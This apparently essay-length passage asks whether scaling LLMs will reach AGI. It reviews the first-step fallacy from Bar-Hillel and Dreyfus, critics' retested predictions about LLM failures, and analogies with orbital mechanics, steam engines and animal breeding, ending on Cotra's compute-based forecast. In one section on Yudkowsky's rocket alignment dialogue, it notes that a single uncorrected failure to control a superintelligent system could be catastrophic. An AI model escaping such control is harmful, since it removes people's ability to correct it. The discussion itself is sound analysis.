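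In 1967 Bar-Hillel illustrated the fallacy with chess, arguing that if a computer plays the first six or seven moves well, we can't infer that it will play the rest of the game well. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same conference that a program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt already played like a talented person with two years' experience, so Bar-Hillel publicly admitted that he seemed to be wrong. Later he went to MIT and played against the program. It answered within a second or so, always with the textbook move, until he lost patience at move ten and played something no expert would recommend. The program calculated for a minute and a half and made a terrible blunder. Its good opening had depended on following the textbook, so it was weak evidence of how the program would play without one.

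### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this observation into a general criticism of AI. He reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that dramatic early success on simple tasks had usually given way to diminishing returns. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

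He also distinguished two ways progress can slow down. A spacecraft approaching the speed of light can always go a little faster, but each gain takes more energy than the one before. The man in the tree climbs easily until he reaches the top, where climbing better won't get him any higher.

Bar-Hillel complained that people underestimated how hard the remaining steps would be. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) argued that this was too generous, because nobody is entitled to call something a first step without a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal.

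Forty years later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by continuing to climb. His later cases include Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by typing in facts, and Rodney Brooks's plan to work up from insect-like robots to human-like ones. Dreyfus added that AI might be impossible, in which case talk of incremental progress towards it would make no sense. This is harder to defend than his original objection. In 1972 he accepted that someone could in principle build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like a human's, and doubted only that a digital computer would be enough.

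### What became of the stalled projects

More than sixty years have passed since Dreyfus's first review, so we can check what happened to his examples.

| Task | Forecast | State in 1965, according to Dreyfus | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | World champion by 1967 (Herbert Simon, 1957) | No program played even amateur chess | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Mathematics | An important new theorem by 1967 (Simon, 1957) | A celebrated "new" proof turned out to date from about AD 300 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s |
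| Reading print | A whole page at a glance by 1959 (Edwin Reifler, 1957) | Machines coped only with uniform material such as typescript | Machines that read most printed fonts went on sale in the 1970s |
| Translation | A working system "just around the corner" (common in the early 1950s) | The US government had spent about 16 million dollars without getting one | Neural networks produced usable translations of most ordinary text from about 2016 |

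The forecast dates were much too early. Simon allowed ten years for chess, and it took forty. But researchers eventually did all these things, so Dreyfus's examples don't support the view that a project that stalls after a good start will never be finished.

Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves, the basic method of the 1950s, with vastly more computing power and better engineering. This showed that Dreyfus was wrong about chess. He had thought the number of possible positions grew too fast to search, so a program would need something like a human player's sense of which part of the board to look at. But Simon had also predicted that such programs would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and the method that eventually succeeded at chess never achieved that.

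Machine translation improved when researchers changed the method. As late as 1996, Macklovitch's *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* endorsed most of Bar-Hillel's verdict. Neural networks then learned from huge collections of existing translations, and LLMs from text about almost everything, which gave them much of the encyclopaedic knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply. LLMs easily handle his sentence about the box in the pen. Bar-Hillel was right about what the programs of his day lacked, but wrong to think that no machine would ever have it.

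Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of a similar error. Papert thought Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine how a program could do something as a reason to believe no program could. For example, Dreyfus had suggested that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since done.

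### What follows from the fallacy?

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right that early success doesn't guarantee eventual success, but it can still be evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 out of 100 research projects will eventually reach their goals, and that 18 of those 20 have an early success, as do 40 of the other 80. A project with an early success then has a 31 per cent chance of reaching its goal, compared with 20 per cent for all projects and 5 per cent for those without one.

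The tree analogy is persuasive because everyone knows roughly how tall trees grow. Nobody knows whether scaling LLMs has a similar limit, or where that limit would be. A critic who uses the analogy therefore needs a separate reason to think that scaling will stop producing progress.

*The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson in an online course about LLMs by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington, describes the fallacy as the belief that surprisingly large recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. Bergstrom and West hear it when people say that LLMs can't do mathematics or write good scientific papers yet but will only get better. They accept that LLMs will improve somewhat, so their case against AGI depends on the particular limits they describe.

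One of these is that LLMs cope badly with rare events, which hardly appear in the training data. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who points out that a self-driving car trained on millions of miles can still crash into an overturned lorry, while a person taking a first driving lesson would know to stop. Another is model collapse, the gradual loss of quality when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. They compare it to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying each new copy until nobody can read it.

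The lesson dates from early 2025, and mathematics has since become one of the things LLMs do best. Model collapse is real, but it depends on training on unchecked model output. If a program tests each answer and discards the wrong ones, as in the training of reasoning models, errors need not build up in the same way. The point about rare events is more serious, because developers can't check answers for situations that nobody has thought of.

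### Failures that later models overcame

Critics have also been wrong about the limits of larger models. In January 2020 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, published simple questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 had got wrong. When a prompt described someone putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Marcus concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

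GPT-3 came out later that year and did better, so Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote harder questions. In one, a host needs to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3's answer was to saw the door in half. In another, somebody adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

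In *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave both sets of questions to a newer version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and scored 4.5 on the six he tried from the second set. For instance, its answer to the table question was now to remove the legs. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's to the training data. He concluded that when a critic lists an AI system's mistakes, people should expect a bigger model to fix most of them within a year or two.

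Alexander made a bet on this with a reader called Vitor, who thought image generators struggled with detailed instructions because they lacked something fundamental. Alexander claimed victory prematurely after three months, then again in 2025 in a post called "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

Alexander acknowledged that somebody could have fixed the faults of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, one at a time without making it intelligent. He wrote that Marcus might be right that LLMs lack something essential, but that the mistakes Marcus had listed were not evidence of it, because larger models had stopped making them.

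Other people also underestimated the effect of size. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits being surprised that GPT-3, over ten times larger than any earlier network, did not run into diminishing returns. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, written after GPT-3, argued that scaling mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and forecast that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. This forecast is hard to reconcile with models that solve competition mathematics, though reinforcement learning as well as size contributed to that ability.

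Forecasts that a panel made in advance are better evidence than anecdotes, such as examples chosen by one critic and retested by one blogger. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts had underestimated progress on benchmarks. Their median forecast for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 14 per cent, but models reached 33 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the forecast and the score may refer to different sets of problems. LiveCodeBench Pro is also a short test that a program can mark, and we would expect progress on such tests even if LLMs lacked a major idea needed for AGI.

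### How Marcus replied, and which predictions held

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that later models were more likely to get any given question right, but wrote that there had been "zero qualitative change". He and Davis had complained about whole categories of reasoning, such as physical, biological and social, and nobody could seriously claim that a model had mastered any of them. OpenAI had also never given them the access it had promised, so they had to rely on about 150 examples that somebody ran for them unofficially.

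Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't have noticed any that the new model had become worse at. This bias can be large because these models answer partly at random. A model with an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right will fail about 50, then get about 25 of those right on a second try without having improved. When Davis ran the full set on the newer model, he found a much smaller improvement and some new mistakes. This makes Alexander's scores weaker evidence of progress, but it doesn't explain the longer record of improvement.

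Marcus offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected the same thing. Marcus also correctly expected GPT-4 to remain unreliable, and OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors. But Marcus had allowed that it might take three paragraphs to confuse the model where one had been enough before. A determined critic could still find some mistakes in a model that had improved a great deal.

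Marcus's larger claims are harder to judge. In March 2022 he published "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Three years later he looked back on it in a Fortune article, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), and argued that adding data and chips no longer brought the returns it once had. If he meant that models would stop improving, he was wrong, since GPT-4 appeared a year after the first article and scores have kept rising. If he meant that companies could not rely on larger pretraining runs alone, he was closer to the truth, as OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 suggests.

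Marcus also predicted that longer reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data. Epoch AI detected a speed-up only on measures dominated by those subjects, which fits his prediction fairly well. Marcus also told investors to expect a major market correction, "possibly soon", but this had not happened by October 2026.

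The claim that matters most for AGI is that an LLM will never form a reliable model of the world unless developers combine it with something else, such as explicit symbolic rules. Marcus does not regard LLMs' failures as proof of this, and in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he objects that Alexander wrongly attributed the word "prove" to him. The claim could still be true, but the mistakes that Marcus and Davis collected between 2020 and 2022 now give it little support, because later models, which were still LLMs, could correct most of them.

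### Would it be odd for progress to stop near human level?

In the dialogue with Tsvi, Abram Demski gave a reason to expect progress to continue that doesn't depend on any list of mistakes. GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary school pupil in 2018, and later models wrote like older and older students. By 2023 GPT-4 was like an undergraduate in every subject at once, and a year later Claude 3 Opus was like a graduate student. Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. (Demski also noted that GPT-4 still made primary school mistakes in arithmetic, so the comparison is loose.)

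The argument assumes that the method's limit has nothing to do with people. If the limit could lie anywhere on a very long scale of ability, it would be unlikely to lie in the short stretch between a schoolchild and a professor. Tsvi replied that people wrote the training data, so a system that learns by imitating human work could well level off somewhere in the human range. Demski agreed that this reply defeated the argument as it stood.

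Demski then argued that each new method of training had raised the limit. For a model that only predicts text, the limit is at best whatever people can produce in large quantities. Training on human preferences raises it, at best, to whatever people can recognise as good, since people can often judge answers they could not have written. In practice the limit is lower, because companies collect these judgements quickly and a network imitates them imperfectly. When a program checks the answers, nobody has to produce the solution or judge it by eye. For example, it takes a while to find the factors of 8,633 by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 equals 8,633.

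Even imitation doesn't strictly limit a model to the level of the best person it imitates. If three doctors each make the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. A model that learned from all three might therefore do better than any of them.

Demski also thought that LLMs might combine existing knowledge to reach every conclusion that follows from it, and then go beyond deduction by spotting patterns. In an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, for example, LLMs that had seen only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its code. This did not impress Tsvi, who thought the models had attached a new label to ideas they already had, whereas a child forms the idea of a chair largely independently and learns the word afterwards.

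Tsvi's deeper objection is that the training data leave out most of the thinking that produced them. Mathematicians publish a finished proof and rarely describe their false starts, the half-formed ideas they dropped, or the hunches that led them to drop those ideas. Even a model trained on every published proof would have very little data on how people discover things.

Reinforcement learning partly answers this, because the model makes its own false starts and learns which ones to abandon. But it learns this only on problems that somebody has set and a program can check. Demski has rebutted the reason for expecting progress on such problems to stop near human level, which chess programs passed long ago. Nobody can specify in advance how to check an attempt to found a new science, so there Demski's argument depends on skills carrying over from the checkable problems. Some skills have carried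 over so far, since reasoning models also improved on many tasks outside their training, but Demski had no example as distant from that training as a new science.

### A trend that lasted and one that did not

Moore's law is the best-known example of a trend that continued for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another ten years. The number later doubled about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the largest chips of the 2020s have over 100 billion.

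People in the 1970s had two good reasons to expect the trend to last. The smallest features on that first microprocessor were nearly 20,000 times as wide as the spacing between repeating units in a silicon crystal, so engineers could see that they had plenty of room to shrink them. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM also worked out that transistors would keep getting faster and using less power as they shrank, so a chip could hold more of them without overheating. The industry still had to invent new manufacturing methods every few years, but it knew what each one had to achieve.

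Dictionary-based translation had neither advantage. A larger dictionary covered more words, but Bar-Hillel gave a sentence made entirely of common words that no dictionary would help translate. He also explained why, which made his criticism much stronger than a general warning about first steps. The programs were getting better at looking up words, but most of what they still lacked was knowledge of the world. Anyone who read him in 1960 had good reason to expect that method to stall, but not to conclude that every other method would.

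LLMs resemble both transistors and early machine translation. As with transistors, progress is fairly predictable, since the loss falls as developers spend more, but developers have no equivalent of Dennard's analysis to explain why a lower loss should lead to general intelligence. As with machine translation, critics have repeatedly offered examples like the box in the pen, but larger or differently trained models have handled most of them. To repeat Bar-Hillel's success, a critic needs a task on which successive models make no progress and an explanation of why more of the same training wouldn't help.

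## What does the comparison with orbital mechanics show?

By 1903, anyone with a little mathematics could calculate what a rocket would have to do to leave the Earth, although nobody had built one that came close. People therefore knew the path to spaceflight before they followed it. If AI companies knew the path to AGI in the same way, they would still have a lot of work to do, but they could tell an outsider how far they had to go and why their method would get them there. Supporters of scaling can answer that many technologies worked long before anyone could explain them, and that AGI may be another.

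### What people knew before anyone left the ground

Orbital mechanics is the physics of how bodies move under gravity, and Isaac Newton laid its foundations in 1687. In one of his thought experiments, a cannon on a very high mountain fires a ball horizontally. The ball curves down and hits the ground, and a faster ball lands further away. If there were no air, a ball fired at about 7.9 kilometres per second would circle the planet and return to the cannon, because the Earth's surface would curve away beneath it as quickly as it fell. At about 11.2 kilometres per second, it would never come back.

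This escape speed follows from two quantities that people could already measure in Newton's day, the strength of gravity at the surface (g, about 9.8 metres per second per second) and the radius of the Earth (R, about 6,370 kilometres):

escape speed = √(2gR) = √(2 × 9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 11,200 metres per second

Newton could also test his theory at the distance of the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be about 3,600 times weaker there. The Moon's acceleration towards the Earth would then be 0.0027 metres per second per second. Calculating it from the size of the Moon's orbit and the time it takes to go round gives the same figure. People therefore had good evidence, nearly three centuries before they travelled to the Moon, that the physics of falling stones also applied there.

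Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, added the other half of the calculation in 1903. (Several people worked it out independently, including the British mathematician William Moore about ninety years earlier.) A rocket pushes itself forward by throwing part of its mass backward. When it burns 1 per cent of its current mass, it gains about 1 per cent of the speed at which the exhaust leaves the engine. Adding up these small gains until the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

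Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, v_e is the exhaust speed, m0 is the rocket's mass with fuel, m1 is its mass without fuel, and ln is the natural logarithm. The mass ratio m0/m1 that a rocket needs to leave the Earth is e (about 2.718) raised to the power 11.2/v_e. The table leaves out air resistance and the speed a real rocket loses to gravity while its engines burn.

| Exhaust speed | Typical fuel | Mass with fuel ÷ mass without | Fuel's share of the total |
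|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 km/s | Gunpowder, roughly | 73,000 | 99.999% |
| 3.0 km/s | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | 42 | 97.6% |
| 4.4 km/s | Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | 13 | 92.2% |

Suppose an engineer makes every part of a rocket ten times heavier, including the fuel. Both masses in the ratio grow tenfold, so the ratio and the final speed stay the same. The bigger rocket can carry ten times the cargo, but if the small one was too slow to leave the Earth, the big one will be too.

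Engineers could also see from the equation why they would need stages. Suppose that tanks and engines make up a tenth of a rocket's fuelled weight. Even without cargo, its mass ratio can't exceed 10, which gives a top speed of 6.9 km/s with kerosene and 10.1 km/s with hydrogen, neither of which is enough to leave the Earth. But a rocket that drops its empty tanks on the way no longer has to accelerate them. With three kerosene stages that each supply a third of the speed, a rocket weighing about 110 tonnes at launch can send one tonne of cargo away from the Earth. With two hydrogen stages, 25 tonnes is enough. The Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, had three stages, with kerosene in the lowest and hydrogen in the other two.

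Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay about technologies that AI might invent after AGI, argues that people can usefully analyse machines they can't yet build. It notes that Tsiolkovsky's calculation ruled out gunpowder and supported liquid fuels 41 years before any rocket reached space. Its other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communications satellites that stay above one point on the equator about 19 years before they were in use. Clarke could calculate exactly where to put them, because the square of an orbit's period is proportional to the cube of its radius. The Moon takes 27.3 days to orbit at 384,000 kilometres, so a satellite that takes one day must be about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre.

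*An extended rocket alignment analogy* notes that Newtonian mechanics was useful but not sufficient for reaching the Moon, and that many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theory. Engineers had to build engines that didn't shake apart and capsules that survived re-entry. But the theory helped engineers learn from failures. In January 1959 the Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres because of a badly timed engine burn. The engineers knew what path it should have taken, so they could work out what had gone wrong, and Luna 2 hit the Moon that September.

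### The same calculation for scaling

In the rocket equation, each doubling of the mass ratio adds the same amount of speed, about 2.1 km/s for an exhaust speed of 3.0 km/s. Sam Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources has the same form. Rocket engineers faced these diminishing returns too, so the returns are not by themselves a reason to doubt that a path is known.

But rocket engineers also knew what speed they had to reach. They needed 11.2 km/s, and each doubling added 2.1 km/s, so they needed about 5.4 doublings. A developer can use the scaling formula to estimate how far a model's loss will fall, but nobody knows how low the loss must be for the model to be AGI, or whether any loss would be low enough.

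The irreducible loss, the E in the scaling formula, could serve as a target. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) thinks a model that reached it would be able to automate most cognitive work, including making better AI. This is plausible if, as Ilya Sutskever argues, predicting text well enough requires understanding what it describes. But the formula reaches E only with infinitely many parameters and infinite text. Similarly, the rocket equation allows any speed if the mass ratio can be infinite, but engineers needed to know that a ratio of 42 or 13 would be enough. Patel thinks models won't get anywhere near the irreducible loss unless developers find a way to generate useful training data.

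People also have more reason to trust the rocket equation than the scaling formula beyond the cases they have tried. The rocket equation follows from the conservation of momentum, which physicists had tested on objects from billiard balls to planets. The scaling formula has no such theory behind it, so developers have no independent law to show that the curve will hold for a much larger model than any before.

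*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* mentions theorems about probability and information that are true, but says it is unclear exactly how they constrain minds. For example, generative AI can compress an image far more than most people would have thought possible. This violates no theorem, because much of what is needed to rebuild the image is already in the model. A mathematical limit on communication therefore may not be much of a limit in practice, whereas an engineer can calculate a rocket's top speed from its exhaust speed and mass ratio.

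Without such a theory, it is harder to claim to know how far away AGI is, and there is one less reason to believe that the current recipe is sufficient. But the recipe is no less likely to work. Someone who had never heard of Tsiolkovsky could in principle have kept building bigger and better rockets until one left the Earth.

### Rockets and ships in arguments about AI

The best-known use of orbital mechanics in writing about AI, "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), concerns a different question. It is a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded, and set in a world that has aircraft but hasn't discovered Newton's physics or calculus. Alfonso assumes that pilots will reach the Moon by pointing a "spaceplane" at it and steering as they go. Beth, a researcher, replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky, and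 that one pointed at the Moon won't get there.

Beth's institute is studying how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso finds this irrelevant because nobody plans to fire spaceplanes out of cannons. Beth agrees that nobody does, but says that anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

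Yudkowsky is writing about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Beth worries about where the rocket will go, and her argument doesn't depend on how soon engineers can build one powerful enough to get there. A reader can therefore accept her argument and still think that scaling will produce AGI, which would make the alignment problem more urgent. Trial and error is also less dangerous in capability research. In the dialogue with Tsvi, Abram Demski notes that capability researchers who fail can try again, whereas a single uncorrected failure to control a superintelligent system could kill everyone.

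Beth's method does apply to scaling. She looks for an easier problem that people could solve if they understood the subject well enough to solve the hard one. For scaling, an easier problem might be using a model's loss to predict its scores on ordinary language tests. Researchers can do this for some tests but not for many others. If a company claims it can use its theory of scaling to predict when AGI will arrive, outsiders could reasonably ask it to predict those other scores first.

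In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander makes a comparison with spaceflight that is closer to the question about scaling. He was reviewing the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AGI would arrive, which she based on the computing power it might need. Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist decides that a ship will do so once it is as big as the Moon. In 1858 the largest ship was about 200 metres long, and ships were doubling in length roughly every 18 years. The scientist takes the Moon's diameter to be 350 kilometres, a tenth of its real value, and calculates that ships need 10.8 more doublings and will travel through space in 2052.

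The scientist correctly extrapolates a real trend, but in a quantity that doesn't make ships fly. Alexander thinks one could accuse Cotra of the same mistake, because vast computing power is no use to people who don't know how to make a machine think. But he also gives the counterargument that computing power can partly replace understanding. With enough of it, somebody could rerun evolution until intelligence appeared, or play perfect Go by searching every possible game. Alexander's Victorian scientist can similarly argue that people could stand a very long ship on its end and climb it into space.

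How well the joke works depends on how much computing power can make up for a poor method. Alexander reports an exchange about this among readers of an essay in which Yudkowsky also criticised Cotra's forecast. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of scaling could make chatbots like ELIZA competitive with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each method has a range in which more computing power improves it, and that returns fall steeply above that range. On his model, a new method often helps mainly by extending the range. The Transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with scale, fits this model well. The current recipe could also have a limit under Xu's model, which gives no way to calculate where that limit is.

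The joke was also weak evidence of whether Cotra was right. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions that critics had challenged held up well, and Cotra correctly expected scaling to drive progress, but her central estimate, in the 2050s, now looks too late.

### Can an aeroplane reach the Moon?

Patel's essay is mostly a debate between two invented characters, a Believer in scaling and a Skeptic. In an argument about data, the Skeptic remarks that no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the Moon. The Skeptic estimates that LLMs have already learned from as much text as a person would take in over 20,000 years, yet still reason poorly, and suggests that even two billion years' worth might not be enough.

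The remark about the aeroplane is true, and we know why. Wings need air to hold the plane up, and a jet engine needs oxygen from the air to burn its fuel. The altitude record for a jet aircraft is just under 38 kilometres, and the Moon is 384,000 kilometres away. More fuel lets a plane stay up longer, but it can't make up for the lack of air. The Skeptic has no similar explanation of why more text or computing power could not get an LLM to AGI, and instead lists failures, such as a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't say who her son was.

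Part of the Skeptic's case is also out of date. In December 2023 the Skeptic could say that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning increases a model's underlying abilities. OpenAI released its first reasoning models nine months later. Researchers can still argue about how much these models gained new abilities and how much they only became more reliable, but reinforcement learning clearly improved what they could do in practice.

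Jet fuel is mostly kerosene, and the first stage of the Saturn V burned a similar refined kerosene. The fuel was good enough, but the rocket also had to carry its own oxygen and drop its empty tanks. In 1930 it would have been wrong to conclude either that kerosene was a dead end for spaceflight or that airliners needed only bigger tanks to reach space. Similarly, LLMs could be an essential part of AGI even if scaling them in their current form never produces it.

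The Believer prefers a comparison with brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that a human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. In rodents, larger brains gain far fewer neurons for their weight. The Believer infers that evolution found a design that scales well in primates and then enlarged it, so a chimpanzee's mistakes never proved that its kind of brain had a fundamental limit. Unlike orbital mechanics, this comparison involves general intelligence. But if some brains scale well and others don't, the comparison depends on which kind LLMs resemble, and neuron counts in primates don't show that.

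### Inventions that came before the theory

The Believer also argues that scaling can keep working even if no one can fully explain why it must, because inventions usually come before theory. The steam engine, for example, was invented a century before people fully understood thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't work out the limit on how much work any engine can get from heat until 1824. In between, James Watt and others made steam engines several times more efficient.

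Carnot's result resembles Tsiolkovsky's. An engine that takes in heat at 150 °C and gives it off at 30 °C can turn at most 28 per cent of the heat into work, however well people build it. Hotter steam raises the limit. Watt improved the steam engine without knowing this, but he did not have to show that better engines would eventually turn into something else. He was improving a machine that already did the job its owners wanted, and they could tell how much better it had become by weighing the coal it burned.

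People who tried to build perpetual motion machines also worked without thermodynamics. An inventor in 1700 could have used better bearings and balance to make a wheel spin for ten minutes, then an hour, then most of a day. This progress would have been steady and measurable, but it would never have led to a wheel that turned forever. We remember the steam engine as a case of practice coming before theory because it worked. Epoch AI, which picked its own examples to illustrate its argument, acknowledges that the record might look much less rosy if we could also see all the failed attempts.

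Early aircraft are a closer parallel to AI in one respect, since people knew from birds that flight was possible, just as we know from humans that general intelligence is possible. When the Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, physicists had no complete theory of how a wing produces lift. But the Wrights had measured the lift of about 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and used the results to calculate how large a wing and how powerful an engine they needed. They wanted at least eight horsepower, and the engine their mechanic built gave about twelve. A developer who knew what loss AGI required would be in a similar position, even without a theory of intelligence.

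In one of the two futures Demski describes in his dialogue with Tsvi, today's LLMs resemble the first aeroplanes and cars. They do what people hoped for, but badly, because nobody perfects a technology at the first attempt. The Wrights' first flight covered 37 metres, which was hardly useful, but the plane did fly. Whether LLMs resemble that plane depends on whether they already have a little of the ability AGI needs, and Demski thinks they do. In his terms, they have mostly crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) and a little fluid intelligence (working out something new). He takes Tsvi to think they have no fluid intelligence. If Tsvi were right about that, LLMs would be more like Dreyfus's man in the tree.

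Daniel Kokotajlo's example of animal breeding avoids this difficulty, because breeders started with animals that already had a little of what they wanted. They bred cows to give more milk and sheep to grow more wool for thousands of years before anyone understood genes. Breeding can also produce traits far beyond anything in the original stock. Researchers in Illinois who began selecting maize for oily kernels in 1896 eventually raised the oil content from about 5 per cent to about 20. But breeders can select only among differences that already appear in the animals or plants, so they have no way to start breeding pigs for wings when no pig is born with even the beginnings of them.

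Tsvi thinks AI developers have no comparable stock to select from. Emulations of whole human brains would supply one, according to *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Tsvi would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were modifying and mixing such emulations, because brains already contain the abilities that researchers want.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of breeding too, and Patel's Believer describes how it could work. If a model completes a long proof once in 100 attempts, training can reward that attempt and others like it until the model succeeds 10 times in 100, then 90. Developers can then move on to longer proofs. This shows that LLMs do supply a stock to select from, at least for proofs and programs. It also suggests that the process would stop at work where a model's attempts never succeed, or where nobody can tell which are better,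 because there would be nothing to reward. Whether Kokotajlo's comparison holds for AGI therefore depends on whether LLMs ever make a promising start on such work and whether anyone can recognise it.

Tsvi argues in the dialogue that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms, and that a piece of silicon doesn't contain them by default, just as piles of steel don't happen to be bridges. Demski accepts this but says that a bridge becomes much more likely when people are trying to build one. He also asks whether the same argument would have shown, before anyone built a bridge, that bridges must be a long way off.

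Demski is right that effort matters, but we don't have the missing ideas until that effort produces them. Tsvi's essay describes the mistake of saying that we already have all the understanding we need because, if we needed more, somebody would find it. That may be a good reason to expect AGI, but it assumes that the search still has to succeed.

The history of bridges doesn't clearly favour either of them. Roman builders put up stone arches that still stand, using rules of thumb and no modern theory of forces. American engineers in the 1930s had much more theory, and they built suspension bridges with longer spans and slimmer decks until the wind twisted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge apart in 1940, four months after it opened. They had allowed for the steady pressure of the wind but not for the way it could make such a light, flexible deck twist further with each swing. This effect had hardly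 mattered on heavier bridges, so the earlier successes gave them little warning.

### What decides whether a comparison applies

These examples differ most in whether people could already do a little of what they wanted. Newcomen's engine pumped water and the Wrights' plane flew, so later engineers only had to improve them. An early rocket that rose a few kilometres was still a long way from reaching the Moon, and engineers needed the rocket equation to work out how much further they had to go. LLMs already do some paid work, so under OpenAI's economic definition of AGI they look fairly similar to the early engines. Under Tsvi's definition, they resemble those engines only if they already show some ability to figure out new ways of figuring things out.

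It also matters whether people are increasing the right quantity. Aircraft designers know that more fuel won't get a plane above the atmosphere, and rocket engineers know that making the whole rocket bigger won't make it faster. They know this from physics, but they could also have learned it by comparing vehicles of different sizes. Developers can similarly check whether a failure becomes rarer as models grow.

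None of these comparisons is evidence about AI by itself. People would have invented steam engines before thermodynamics whether the current recipe is sufficient, needs modest changes or lacks a major idea, so the example doesn't favor any of these hypotheses over the others. It only refutes the claim that people can't build something before they have a theory of it. The rocket equation similarly refutes the claim that nobody can know a path before following it.

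A large and fair sample of technologies could still help someone choose a starting probability. A researcher would have to list every technology that improved steadily without a theory and count how many achieved what their supporters promised, giving forgotten failures such as perpetual motion machines the same weight as successes such as the steam engine. Even then, people would disagree about which of those technologies LLMs most resemble, and they could settle that only by studying LLMs.

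## Can the distance to AGI be calculated?

Several forecasters have tried to calculate the distance to AGI. They pick a quantity that researchers can measure, decide what value of it AGI would require, and work out when current trends will reach that value. The best-known attempts use the computing power needed for training, the length of text a model can write before a reader can tell it from a person's, and the length of task a model can complete. Engineers could use physics to calculate what a rocket needed to leave the Earth decades before they built one. AI forecasters have no comparable theory, so they can be wrong about the value AGI requires even if they are right about the trend.

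### Computing power and the brain

The oldest method compares computers with brains. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 how many operations a brain performs each second and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

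A computer as fast as a brain would still need training, and *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computing power that would take. TAI, or transformative AI, here means a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is close to the economic definition of AGI but not the same.

She began with an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and assumed that a model would need ten times as many because its design would probably be cruder. She inferred from the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then used a scaling law to estimate how many training examples it would need.

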